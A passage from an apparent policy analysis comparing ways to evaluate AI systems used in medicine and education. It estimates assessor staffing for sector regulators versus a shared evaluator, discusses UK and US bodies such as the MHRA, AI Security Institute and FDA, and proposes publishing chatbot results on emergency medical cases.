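- If the sector regulators' assessors do everything, the work takes 200 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 weeks a year. At 45 working weeks per person, that is 40 people.
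- If a shared evaluator spends 20 weeks on each of the 15 new versions, it needs 300 weeks. The product tests take another 600, which makes 900 weeks, or 20 people.

The saving depends on general results carrying over to the products. They will not always do so, because a filter can hide a model's fault and a badly written instruction can create a new one. If assessors had to repeat half of the general testing on each finished product, the total would rise to 1,500 weeks, or about 33 people. That is still fewer than 40, and the model itself would get 20 weeks of testing instead of a hurried two from each assessor.

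A single agency could in theory make the same saving. But it would have to recruit the clinical and teaching experts who now work elsewhere, and it would spend its first few years arguing with the FDA or the MHRA about where its authority ends.

### Starting from what exists

For medicine, the shared evaluator seems the best of the three designs, and Britain is fairly close to having it. The MHRA has legal powers and a plan, and the AI Security Institute has the testers. Parliament would have to link the two bodies and give the institute a right of access. The United States also has a regulator and a testing body, but the FDA's proposed master file would be voluntary, as is every test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

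In education, a shared evaluator would have no regulator to report to. England's scheme could fill that role if its certificate became compulsory, if someone independent of the tutoring programme could withdraw it, and if it eventually covered learning as well as safety. Those are large changes to a proposal that is still out for consultation. Until they are made, the evaluator could send its findings directly to schools, in language that head teachers can use.

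In two of the designs, no regulator would cover a general chatbot, because its maker claims neither a medical nor a teaching use. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, deals with illegal content and material harmful to children, so wrong advice about a fever is outside its remit. A single AI agency could cover general chatbots, which is the best remaining argument for having one.

A shared evaluator could cover part of the gap even if no company says its chatbot is intended for medicine or education. After each major update, it could test every widely used chatbot on the same 200 emergency cases and a set of conversations in which a pupil asks for answers, then publish the results by name. If each answer took five minutes to mark, one doctor would need about 17 hours to mark the emergency cases for each chatbot. Publishing the results would not remove a bad product from use, but a company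 whose chatbot ranked last on chest pain would find it harder to say that people don't use it for medical advice.
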